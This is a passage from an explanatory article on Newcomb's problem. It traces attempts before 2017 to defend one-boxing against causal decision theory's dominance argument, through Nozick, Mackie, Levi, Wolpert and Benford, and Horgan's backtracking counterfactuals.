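# One-boxing revisions of counterfactual and causal decision theory before 2017

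## Newcomb's problem and the causal case for taking both boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person chooses between two options after someone has predicted the choice and set the payoffs accordingly. Two principles of choice that agree in nearly all everyday decisions conflict here, and philosophers still disagree about which to give up.

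Two theories have dominated the debate over Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the outcomes a person should expect on learning that she performs them. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the outcomes she can expect them to cause. EDT usually favours taking only one box, the choice that leaves people rich, while CDT favours taking both. Between 1969 and 2017 several philosophers tried to defend one-boxing, or at least explain its appeal, without valuing an act for the good outcomes it indicates. Some reinterpreted the phrase "if I had chosen otherwise". Others evaluated a disposition, a commitment or the act of a group, or put the decision at a different point in the causal order. All of them had to address the same strong causal argument for taking both boxes.

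### The boxes and the evidential calculation

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. It is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. The chooser knows all of this.

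| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Readers of *Scientific American* sent in many letters when the magazine ran the puzzle in 1973, and Nozick reviewed them for Gardner, its mathematics columnist. Gardner printed Nozick's report in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the others thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent, and five proposed some form of cheating.

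Many of the one-boxers had done a short calculation. Suppose the chooser learns that she takes one box. She should then be 99% confident that the predictor foresaw it. If she learns instead that she takes both, she should be 99% confident that the opaque box is empty. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

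These are the evidential values of the two acts, and on them EDT recommends one box. (Readers who check the first figure against Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, will find $999,000 in one passage. It is a slip, and the correct $990,000 appears later in the same work.)

EDT can recommend one-boxing even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If the predictor's reliability is r, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × r, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 × r + $1,001,000 × (1 − r), which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. One-boxing is worth more when $2,000,000 × r exceeds $1,001,000, so when r is above 0.5005. The cutoff is so low because the sure $1,000 is only a thousandth of the prize. More generally, EDT favors one-boxing whenever the probability of getting the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The calculation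 assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, and Nozick pointed out that the cutoff would move for someone who values money differently.

### The dominance argument

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the payoffs. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. If the box is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Two-boxing brings $1,000 more in either case, so it is better. Raising the predictor's accuracy to 100% doesn't change this argument, since a one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 has still passed up the other $1,000.

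Dominance arguments can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the possible states of the world (passing and failing, a full box and an empty one) are independent of the act. This independence can be probabilistic or causal, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that the choice between the two separates EDT from CDT. The student's argument fails under either requirement, but the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem goes through if the states need only be causally independent of the act. It fails if they must be probabilistically independent, so that learning of the act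 would not change one's confidence in them.

Nozick had considered the probabilistic condition in his original essay and rejected it because of cases like one he retold in Gardner's column. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both a fatal disease in a person's thirties and a tendency towards scholarly life. The other had neither the gene nor the tendency. The son would slightly prefer to be an academic, but he notices that choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he becomes a baseball player. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about his parentage but does not change it, so he should take the career he prefers. Nozick concluded that whether dominance applies depends on whether acts influence the states, which they do not in Newcomb's problem.

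### Expected utility with counterfactuals

For a few years it looked as though the two-boxer had to choose dominance over the principle of maximising expected utility. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, a letter he had written in May 1972, showed how to keep both. His proposal was to weight outcomes by the probability of a counterfactual, a conditional about what would happen if the agent were to act in a certain way. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the idea into the first full statement of CDT. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, writes their formula this way:

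U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

Here A is an act, O ranges over the possible outcomes, V(O) is how much the agent values an outcome, and A □→ O means "if I were to do A, O would come about". EDT uses the same sum but instead weights each V(O) by the conditional probability of O given A.

Let q be the chooser's probability that the opaque box is full. On the usual way of reading counterfactuals, which holds the past fixed while supposing a different act, the contents of the box would be the same whichever option she took. So the probability of "if I took one box, I would get the million" is q, and the probability of "if I took both, I would get the million and the thousand" is also q. Then:

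U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q. A chooser who is almost sure that the box is full (q = 0.99) compares $990,000 for one box with $991,000 for both. One who is almost sure that it is empty (q = 0.01) compares $10,000 with $11,000. The formula now supports taking both boxes, as the dominance argument does, and the predictor's reliability no longer affects the comparison. It still affects what the chooser should expect afterwards. Stalnaker noted that someone who has rationally taken both boxes ought to bet that she has missed the million. Had she taken one, it would have been rational to bet the other way, but choosing differently would have changed only the fair odds, not what was in the box.

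The formula assumes that for every act there is a definite outcome that would follow, which can fail when the outcome depends on chance. Gallow imagines someone asked to pay $100 for a $1 bet on a coin toss. If it is not determinately true that he would lose $99, and not determinately true that he would lose $100, both counterfactuals get probability zero, so the bet has a value of zero, no worse than declining. To avoid this kind of problem, David Lewis preferred to average over hypotheses about how outcomes, or their chances, depend on the agent's acts. In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter, "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do", with probabilities q and 1 − q, and the results are the same as before. Lewis's change therefore does not affect the step most open to a one-boxer's objection, which is giving both counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem the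 same probability.

### The problem as a causal graph

More recent authors often make the same point with a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show direct causal influence. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw Newcomb's problem with four nodes: the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, her act, the prediction and the payoff. Arrows run from the predisposition to the act and to the prediction, and from each of these to the payoff, but no arrow runs from the act to the prediction.

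The act and the prediction are still correlated because the predisposition is their common cause. Similarly, low air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings rain. A falling needle is therefore good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside the model. This removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the arrows out of it in place.

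On this picture, CDT evaluates an act by intervening on the act node. Setting the act to "one box" cuts its link to the predisposition, so the supposition gives no information about the predisposition or the prediction, and only the payoff changes. EDT conditions on the act and leaves every link intact, so one-boxing is evidence about the predisposition and therefore about what is in the box. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a randomised trial could in principle measure the interventional quantity, provided that the predictor could not foresee which act each subject would be assigned. Subjects assigned to take both boxes would then come out $1,000 ahead on average. A one-boxer may well reply that this experiment removes what makes the problem interesting, which is that the predictor has foreseen the choice. That is a fair complaint about the experiment, but it does not by itself supply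 another way of evaluating the act.

### The smoking lesion

A one-boxer could adopt EDT if Newcomb's problem were the only test case, but many people are put off by a family of medical examples with the same structure as Nozick's story of the two fathers. The best known is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares state with figures parallel to Newcomb's. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. The rate among people without the lesion is 1%. The chooser cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer $1,000,000.

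Let p be her probability of getting cancer. Smoking does not affect whether she gets cancer, so under CDT smoking is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and abstaining is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Smoking is worth $1,000 more for every p, so according to CDT she should smoke. Under EDT, the value of smoking also depends on what it would reveal about whether she has the lesion. Having the lesion raises the risk of cancer by 98 percentage points, which costs her $980,000 in expectation. If learning that she smokes would raise her probability of having the lesion by just over a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would exceed the $1,000 she gains from smoking, and according to EDT she should abstain.

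This looks like superstition, because she gives up something she enjoys and her arteries stay as they were. Stalnaker said in 1972 that "only an ostrich" would choose an act merely because it is evidence for something desirable. Defenders of EDT can answer with Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". A reflective smoker can already feel the desire through which the lesion works, so she learns nothing more about the lesion from the fact that she smokes, and EDT lets her smoke. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that the version of EDT that recommends smoking for this reason also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The tickle defence therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to defend one-boxing.

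### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Another objection to CDT is that one-boxers end up richer. On the figures above, they average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) named this challenge and gave the classic two-boxer's reply. Lewis wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for people who would act irrationally. Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that a good enough predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich, and that their wealth is not a sign of good sense.

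Lewis, a two-boxer, did not think this ought to persuade the other side. He tried to build a mirror-image problem in which the predictor leaves the million only for a choice that is irrational by EDT's standard, but found that none is possible. Suppose one-boxing is the irrational choice. Then the predictor rewards one-boxers, so one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational by EDT's standard. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If the two are tied, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing wins by $1,000 and there is no tie. An evidential decision theorist can therefore never expect irrationality, as she understands it, to be richly rewarded, so she has no reason to accept the two-boxer's moral as common ground. Lewis called the result a standoff. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), agrees that the challenge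 does not settle the debate.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reply to the charge that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrationality. They grant that a predictor could enrich only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that this would be no argument for choosing alphabetically. But they argue that such a predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which act they will perform, and anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. They add that calling one-boxing irrational at this point assumes what is in dispute. That seems right, so the two-boxer cannot defend her position just by calling one-boxing irrational. She can still claim that, with the boxes already filled, taking only one costs her $1,000.

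The smoking case strengthens the argument for taking both boxes because it has the same causal structure as Newcomb's problem. A lesion causes both smoking and cancer, just as a predisposition causes both the act and the prediction, and in neither problem does the choice cause the outcome it is correlated with. Yudkowsky and Soares report Gibbard and Harper's argument that nobody can consistently both one-box and smoke. EDT in its simple form one-boxes and abstains, while CDT smokes and takes both boxes. Yet the chooser who would do best across the two problems takes one box and smokes. Nozick had warned that a clear case cannot force the decision in a hard one that resembles it, since whatever makes the second case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. The difference between a predictor who studies the chooser and a lesion in her arteries could be such a reason. It therefore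 remains open whether one-boxing can be defended without also recommending abstinence in the smoking case.

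## 1969 to 1977: arguments that the answer depends on how the predictor works

Nozick was already looking for a difference of this kind in his 1969 essay. He compared Newcomb's problem with cases in which he thought nobody would hesitate to choose the dominant act, and asked why anyone should hesitate over the boxes. One was the case of the son who doesn't know which man is his father. In another, two brothers with the same genes play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A gene disposes its carriers towards the dominant act, so each brother's choice is strong evidence of the other's. Nozick again concluded that dominance applies, because neither choice influences the other.

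The parallels are less clear than they seem. Nozick admitted in a note that the son's preference for scholarship ought to be as strong a sign of the gene as his choice of career. If so, choosing baseball against his own inclination should not reassure him. The example requires an inherited tendency that appears only in people's actual decisions, and Nozick could not see how to work out the details coherently. He also confessed that, in another parallel about a vaccine, he had briefly felt that one should perhaps take the dominated option.

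Nozick came to think that the crucial fact was not that the money is already in the box, though two-boxers often stress this. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, recounts Nozick's variant in which the being makes its prediction, the chooser chooses, and the being then places the money according to its prediction. The box is still unfilled when she chooses, yet she has no more influence over its contents than in the original problem. Since influence is what counts, the answer depends on how the predictor works. If the being sees the future, and so is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander watching the choice, "then there is no problem. You take only what is in the second box." Nozick still favored taking both boxes if the being predicts from the chooser's earlier condition. In Gardner's column he suggested a graduate student from another planet who measures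 her brain.

Nozick also suggested why one-boxing stays tempting even then. Anyone explaining why the box is full has to mention the chooser's act, if only as what the being believed she would do, whereas explaining the son's parentage doesn't require mentioning his career. Nozick thought this could make the act seem to influence the box's contents when it does not.

### Leaving out the mistaken predictions

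In *Newcomb's Paradox Revisited* (1972), Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit argued from the predictor's record that the chooser should take one box. A one-boxer gets nothing, or a two-boxer gets $1,001,000, only if the predictor is wrong. The predictor is hardly ever wrong, so the chooser can discount both outcomes. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

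One way to test this argument is to redraw the table so that the columns show whether the prediction is correct. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright set this version beside the usual one.

| | Prediction correct | Prediction mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row dominates now. But weighting the columns at 99% and 1% just gives the two acts their evidential values again, and the new table hides the fact that the chooser's act helps to settle which column she is in. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it mistaken. CDT therefore can't give the columns the same weights in both rows. If q is her probability that the box is full, "if I took one box, the prediction would be correct" has probability q, while "if I took both, the prediction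 would be correct" has probability 1 − q. Then:

U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = (1 − q) × $1,000 + q × $1,001,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000, as it was with the old columns. Craig, who favours the redrawn table, cites Steven Brams's view that the table fits a predictor with no control over whether its predictions are right. But the relevant control seems to be the chooser's, and she has it once the box is filled.

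Nozick's story of the two fathers raises the same problem for Bar-Hillel and Margalit's argument. In Craig's version, an academic life is worth 100 to the son if he is healthy and −20 if he has the disease, while baseball is worth 95 or −25. If the son discounts the unlikely combinations, the healthy scholar and the sick athlete, he compares −20 with 95 and becomes a baseball player. Nozick called this reasoning wild. So as an argument from what is likely, their case for one-boxing is a shorter version of EDT.

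Bar-Hillel and Margalit leaned towards the view that the discounted outcomes were impossible for the chooser to bring about, not just improbable. Craig quotes their remark that the facts imply there is no free choice, though "one has to behave as if free choice exists". Whether an agent whose choice has been foreseen can do otherwise became a separate dispute.

### Mackie's cases

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1977) asked what might explain the perfect record of the predictor, whom he called "the seer", and what the chooser, "the player", should do under each explanation. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* lists ten such cases with his verdicts.

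In the simplest case, the seer cheats by always putting the money in the closed box and removing it through a hidden trapdoor if the player reaches for both boxes. She should take only the closed box, since taking both would lose her the money. She should also take one box if the game is repeated and the seer learns from each round how to predict the next, because she gives up $1,000 now so that he will predict one-boxing in later rounds. That reason would not apply in a final round.

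If the seer is instead an excellent judge of character, and the player can still shape her character before he judges it, she should make herself the kind of person who takes one box. If he can be fooled, she can do even better by appearing to be a one-boxer and changing her mind at the last minute. In repeated games, Mackie added, she would have to pose each time as a reformed character and then yield to temptation again. Several of Gardner's correspondents had hoped to fool the predictor in a similar way, and Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit.

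The advice is less useful when the seer controls the choice or can predict it infallibly. A hypnotist might decide whether to fill the box and then make each player choose to match. Taking both boxes would be reasonable if one could, but his subjects can't. If the seer instead has infallible knowledge of psychology, the player's character has already fixed what she will do, and Mackie thought it pointless to recommend anything to her.

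In the remaining cases, the player has no reason, based on the predictor's record, to leave the $1,000. The seer may have been extraordinarily lucky, or he may be a hypnotist whose influence a few people can resist, or a psychologist whose very good theory occasionally fails. Mackie would take both boxes in each case, though he noted that a player will find this harder to do when the money is there. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) agree about luck, since past lucky guesses are no evidence that the next guess will be right. They disagree with Mackie when the predictor's success is lawlike, and take one box because they trace the choice and the prediction to a common cause in the player's psychology. This kind of predictor is close to Nozick's brain-measuring student, so Mackie would take both boxes in the version that most philosophers discuss.

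Another possibility is backward causation, in which a cause comes later than its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) presents it as the idea that the usual order of cause and effect is contingent. In Mackie's version, the player's choice causes the earlier prediction, and the prediction causes the seer to fill the box or leave it empty. The player should take one box, because doing so puts the money there. Newcomb thought a variant of the problem was especially difficult for people who believe this is possible. In the variant, the being writes down an integer, choosing a prime only if it foresees one-boxing, and the million is payable only if the number is prime. The difficulty is explaining how a choice could make a number prime. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that it need not. On the backward-causation view, the choice affects which number the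 being wrote.

### What CDT advises for each mechanism

The cases fall into place once each has its own causal graph. In the table below, "contents" means what is in the opaque box.

| How the predictor succeeds | Arrows in the graph | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | None linking act and prediction | Both boxes |
| Reading a predisposition | Predisposition → act; predisposition → prediction → contents | Both boxes |
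| Hypnosis | Prediction → act; prediction → contents | Both boxes, if she can resist |
| A trapdoor | Act → contents | One box |
| Learning over repeated games | Act → later predictions → later contents | One box, except in a final game |
| Backward causation | Act → prediction → contents | One box |

CDT recommends taking one box when the causal graph has a path from the act to money the player cares about and the influence is strong enough. In a single game with the usual prize, the threshold is 0.001, the same as EDT's, but it applies to causal influence instead of evidence.

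Even a player who is merely unsure of the mechanism can have a causal reason to take one box. Suppose she gives probability c to the hypothesis that her act influences the contents as strongly as the predictor's 99% record would suggest, and 1 − c to its having no influence. One-boxing then raises her chance of the million by 0.98 × c, which is worth $980,000 × c, at a cost of $1,000. CDT itself therefore tells her to take one box if c is above roughly 0.00102. Giving a probability of one in nine hundred to there being a trapdoor would be enough. With Mackie's smaller prize of $10,000, the probability would have to exceed about 10%, so his change to the stakes matters more than it seems to. Schmidtz and Wright reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence, and one if they could not rule it out. This may explain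 some of the ordinary appeal of one-boxing, since few people told such a story would be 99.9% sure that their choice had no influence.

### Foreknowledge without backward causation

Craig wanted to justify one-boxing without backward causation. His predictor is God, who knows the choice directly rather than inferring it from the player's character. Mackie and others objected that such foresight requires backward causation. Craig replied that they confuse causing with making true. If a woman takes one box on Tuesday, the proposition that she will do so was already true on Monday. Her act makes the proposition true without causing anything on Monday, and God knows it because he knows all true propositions. In *Newcomb's Paradox* (1975), James Cargile had said of a player watched in this way that "he just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice".

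Craig takes this argument from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. If the player were to take both boxes, God would have believed that she would. If she were to take both and God had believed it, God would have left the opaque box empty. So if she were to take both, the opaque box would be empty. A parallel argument shows that if she were to take only the opaque box, it would be full.

The argument depends on its first premise, which lets God's past belief vary with the present act. On the usual reading of counterfactuals this premise is false, unless something about divine knowledge justifies an exception. Craig's distinction between causing something and making it true might explain how God's beliefs could be accurate. But money in a box is a physical thing, and on his account it is there because of what the chooser will do, which looks very like influence. Craig notes that Lewis used "causal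 influence" broadly, and that Lewis's objection would no longer apply if the choice determined what God foreknew. The name for this relation hardly matters to the decision, because the formula for CDT contains only counterfactuals. If Craig's counterfactuals are true, the formula recommends taking one box.

### The reply that the story excludes these mechanisms

Two-boxers can accept nearly all of this. If there is a trapdoor or a backward cause, they will take one box too, and CDT needs no revision. Their standard reply is that the story rules these mechanisms out. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, say that the prediction need not come before the choice, but what ends up in the box must be causally independent of the choice, or CDT and EDT will give the same advice. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, say that Nozick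 excluded backward causation by requiring only high accuracy, not certainty. That requirement can't exclude it, since a backward cause might also work only 99% of the time. The problem has to state explicitly that the choice does not influence what is in the box.

Price and Liu's *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (2018) questions the two-boxer's assumptions about causation, using an example that Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it contains no bill. After months of this with no ordinary explanation, Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem, because the bill is already in the envelope or it isn't, and silence saves tuppence either way. If the two-boxer denies that saying "Click!" causes the absence of a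 bill because causes must come first, she needs to explain why rational action should respect that rule. If she instead decides what counts as a cause by asking what it is rational to do, CDT can't then tell her what is rational in a disputed case.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies only on the order of events, but the man could also toss a coin each morning to decide whether to speak. If the bills still stay away on the "Click!" days, he has the kind of evidence that would persuade people of a causal influence in any other setting, and CDT can tell him to pay his tuppence. If the pattern disappears, the word was only a sign of something else. A coin would also distinguish a seer who looks ahead from a psychologist who has examined the player's brain, since only the seer would know how it was going to land. Nozick's rules prevent this test within the game, because the being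 leaves the box empty whenever it foresees a random choice. Price and Liu expect that for any such criterion one could imagine a correlation that fails it and is still worth exploiting, but a correlation that vanished as soon as a coin decided would be a poor candidate.

### Mackie's claim that the problem cannot occur

Mackie went further than saying that the answer varies, and held that the paradoxical situation, as people intend it, is "of a kind that simply cannot occur". In the intended story, the player's choice is open to reasoning, the seer's past success gives her good grounds to expect him to be right this time, and her choice doesn't influence the contents of the boxes. Each of Mackie's explanations of the seer's success violates one of these conditions. With the trapdoor or backward causation, the choice influences the contents. With hypnosis or infallible psychology, the choice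 isn't open to reasoning. If the seer has only been lucky, the player has no good grounds to expect another success.

The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) defends much the same view in *against newcomb*. Suppose some mechanism links the prediction to the act. If it fixes the act whatever the player concludes from the payoffs, she has nothing to decide. If her deliberation can still go either way, she can't know beforehand that the prediction will match. On this view, someone who believes she faces Newcomb's problem should revise her beliefs until she no longer believes this.

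Both arguments are weakest in the case of the fallible psychologist, because he could predict the deliberation itself. A chess coach may know that a pupil will think for ten minutes and then take the pawn. This does not make her thinking any less effective, and if the coach has been right 99 times in 100, she can expect him to be right again without knowing what he has predicted. The coach need not be infallible, and the pupil need not be hypnotised. Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, went further and described a deterministic world in which beings many orders of magnitude smaller than the player predict her by observing the particles of her body. Mackie could classify this as infallible psychology and say that her choice is closed. But he would then need the premise that a choice is not open to reason if someone can foresee it from its causes, and listing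 mechanisms does not establish that premise.

### Two kinds of underspecification

In 1975 Isaac Levi found a different gap, in the statistics. As Schmidtz and Wright explain, "the predictor is right 90% of the time" may mean that 90% of the people predicted to take one box do so, and likewise for two-boxing. It doesn't follow that 90% of one-boxers find the million. In an extreme example, a million people play and the predictor foresees one-boxing in only 100 of them. Ninety of these take one box and ten take both. Of the other 999,900, 10% (99,990 people) take one box and find it empty, and the rest take both. Each kind of prediction is right 90% of the time, but only 90 of the 100,080 one-boxers find the million. One-boxers average about $899 and two-boxers about $1,011, so taking both is the better choice even under EDT.

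Levi concluded that the problem as usually stated does not justify either choice, which earned him the label "no-boxer". He is right about loose statements of the problem, but his argument is weaker against Nozick's own version. As Craig points out, Nozick stipulated that everyone who had taken one box got the million and that the "shrewdies" who took both got only $1,000. The usual modern version also avoids Levi's objection by specifying 99% accuracy about one-boxers and 99% about two-boxers. The objection also affects only EDT's recommendation, because CDT's answer is the same whatever these percentages are, as long as the contents are causally independent of the act.

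Wolpert and Benford think that the underspecification lies deeper, and that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. (Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said that he would just take the one box: "why fight a God-like being?") Write y for the player's act and g for the being's guess. Their joint probability can be split in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

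The one-boxer, called Fearful, uses the first line. The being sets P(g | y), the accuracy of its guess for each act, and she sets P(y). If the being is accurate, she does best by making one-boxing certain. The two-boxer, called Realist, uses the second line. The being sets P(g), and he sets the probability of each of his options, which is the same whatever the guess. He does best by taking both boxes.

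Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games can't be combined. If Realist's act is independent of the guess, the being's success rate among one-boxers is the proportion of times it guesses "one box", and its success rate among two-boxers is the proportion of times it guesses "both". These add up to 100%, so they can't both be above 50%. Therefore, if the being is better than chance about each act, Realist can't set his probabilities freely unless he always does the same thing. The result doesn't depend on perfect prediction, so they call the being's exact accuracy a red herring. They argue that dominance and expected utility no longer conflict once someone specifies which game is being played.

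The mathematics is sound, but the two games leave out the case that divides philosophers, in which a predisposition causes both the act and the guess. Fearful's graph has an arrow from the act to the guess. Wolpert and Benford observe that in ordinary game theory this would require the player to move first, and CDT would take one box there too. In Realist's graph nothing connects the act and the guess, so the being's record could only be luck. Representing the predisposition takes a third variable. With it in the graph, the guess can match the act 99% of the time even though changing the act by intervention would not change the guess. A two-boxer can accept both facts. She relies on the second when she asks what she would get if she chose differently, and a one-boxer who accepts the same graph has to explain why she should read that "if" another way.

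## 1981 to 1985: Horgan's defence of one-boxing with backtracking counterfactuals

Terence Horgan defended one-boxing in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981). He agreed that the choice has no causal influence on the opaque box, and that the chooser should ask what she would get if she took one box or both. But he thought she should let the past vary with her choice when she answers. If she took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. Horgan based this on an account of counterfactuals by Lewis, who was a two-boxer.

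### Two ways to read a counterfactual

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, held that counterfactuals are vague and that people resolve the vagueness differently in different contexts. In one of his examples, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. The usual view is that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. This answer assumes that the quarrel still took place. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is normally generous, would help. Lewis accepted each answer in its own context, but not both together.

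Lewis called the first reading of the conditional the standard resolution. On the second reading, the past depends on the present, and "if Jim asked, there would have been no quarrel" is a backtracking counterfactual. Lewis thought people soon return to the standard resolution. When asked whether Jim has lost anything through his pride, they say no, because Jack would have refused anyway.

For ordinary cases, Lewis gave a recipe for the standard resolution in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Among the worlds where the supposition is true, the recipe selects those that match the actual world until shortly before the supposed event, differ from it no more than they must during a short transition, and obey the actual laws of nature afterwards. The counterfactual is true if its second half holds in all the selected worlds. The transition avoids absurd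 jumps, since a match lying a foot from the striking surface needs a moment to get there before anyone can strike it. But in Jim's case, the pride that actually keeps him from asking would somehow have to fail to stop him.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction comes well before any such transition, so the standard resolution keeps the contents of the box fixed, as the two-boxer's argument requires. Lewis allowed that some contexts call for backtracking. Craig reports that Lewis did not think Newcomb's problem was one of them, but Horgan did.

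### The argument with an infallible predictor

The argument is simplest in what Horgan called the limit case, where the chooser is completely certain that the predictor is right. It can be set out in seven steps:

1. The chooser is certain that the prediction matches what she will do.
2. Her certainty does not depend on any belief about which option she will take.
3. For the purposes of her decision, she can therefore ignore worlds in which the prediction is wrong.
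4. So when she asks what would happen if she took one box or both, she should give priority to keeping the prediction right, even if this means a slightly different past.
5. In the nearest world where she takes one box, the predictor foresaw this and filled it. She would get $1,000,000.
6. In the nearest world where she takes both, the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. She would get $1,000.
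7. She should do what would bring her more money, so she should take one box.

Here "infallible" means only that the predictor is never in fact wrong. Craig points out that if it could not possibly be wrong, there would be no possible world in which the chooser takes both boxes and finds the million. Even the standard resolution would then favour one-boxing, and Horgan's special reading would be unnecessary. Horgan's argument addresses the case in which the predictor could make a mistake but the chooser is sure that it has not.

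### The argument with a fallible predictor

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the argument needs probabilities:

1. The chooser is 99% confident that the prediction matches what she will do.
2. Her confidence does not depend on any belief about which option she will take.
3. So she should give worlds with a correct prediction 99% of the weight when she considers either option.
4. If she took one box, she would therefore have a 99% chance of $1,000,000. If she took both, she would have a 99% chance of only $1,000.
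5. She should take one box.

The simplest rule for the remaining 1% is to hold fixed whether the prediction is right, so that if the predictor has made a mistake, it would have made one whichever option she took. The values are then the same as EDT's, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

With q again as her probability that the opaque box is full, the two readings compare as follows.

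| Reading | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Backtracking, predictor certainly right | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Backtracking, predictor 99% reliable | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The formula for expected utility is the same in every row, and only the probabilities of the counterfactuals differ. Horgan's reading also justifies giving "prediction correct" the same weight for both acts, because on that reading the prediction would have been correct whichever act the chooser took. Bar-Hillel and Margalit take this step in their argument, but the standard resolution rules it out.

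### The premise that fails

The two-boxer's dominance argument rests on the premise that either the chooser would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, or she would get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. On the standard resolution this premise has to be true, because the first case holds if the opaque box is full and the second holds if it is empty.

On the backtracking reading, both halves are false in the limit case. Suppose the box is full because the chooser is about to take only that box. The first half is false because, if she took both, the predictor would have left it empty. The second half is false because she would get $1,000,000, not nothing, by taking only that box. The box is still full and the two boxes together still hold $1,001,000, but it no longer follows that she would get $1,001,000 if she took both.

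A one-boxer who has just opened a full box is in the odd position of having to maintain that she would have got only $1,000 by taking both, even though the two boxes together held $1,001,000. Dennis Ahern, whose discussion Craig reports, called this "uncomfortable knowledge" but still thought taking one box was the right strategy.

John Martin Fischer tried to avoid the conflict by arguing that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and keep the dominance argument. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replies that the argument is ingenious but fails. It is hard to see how it could work if the two-boxer is comparing what she would receive from each choice. However the counterfactuals are read, the two boxes together hold more than the opaque box alone, but this supports taking both only if the same money would be there when she did.

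### Why this reading should guide action

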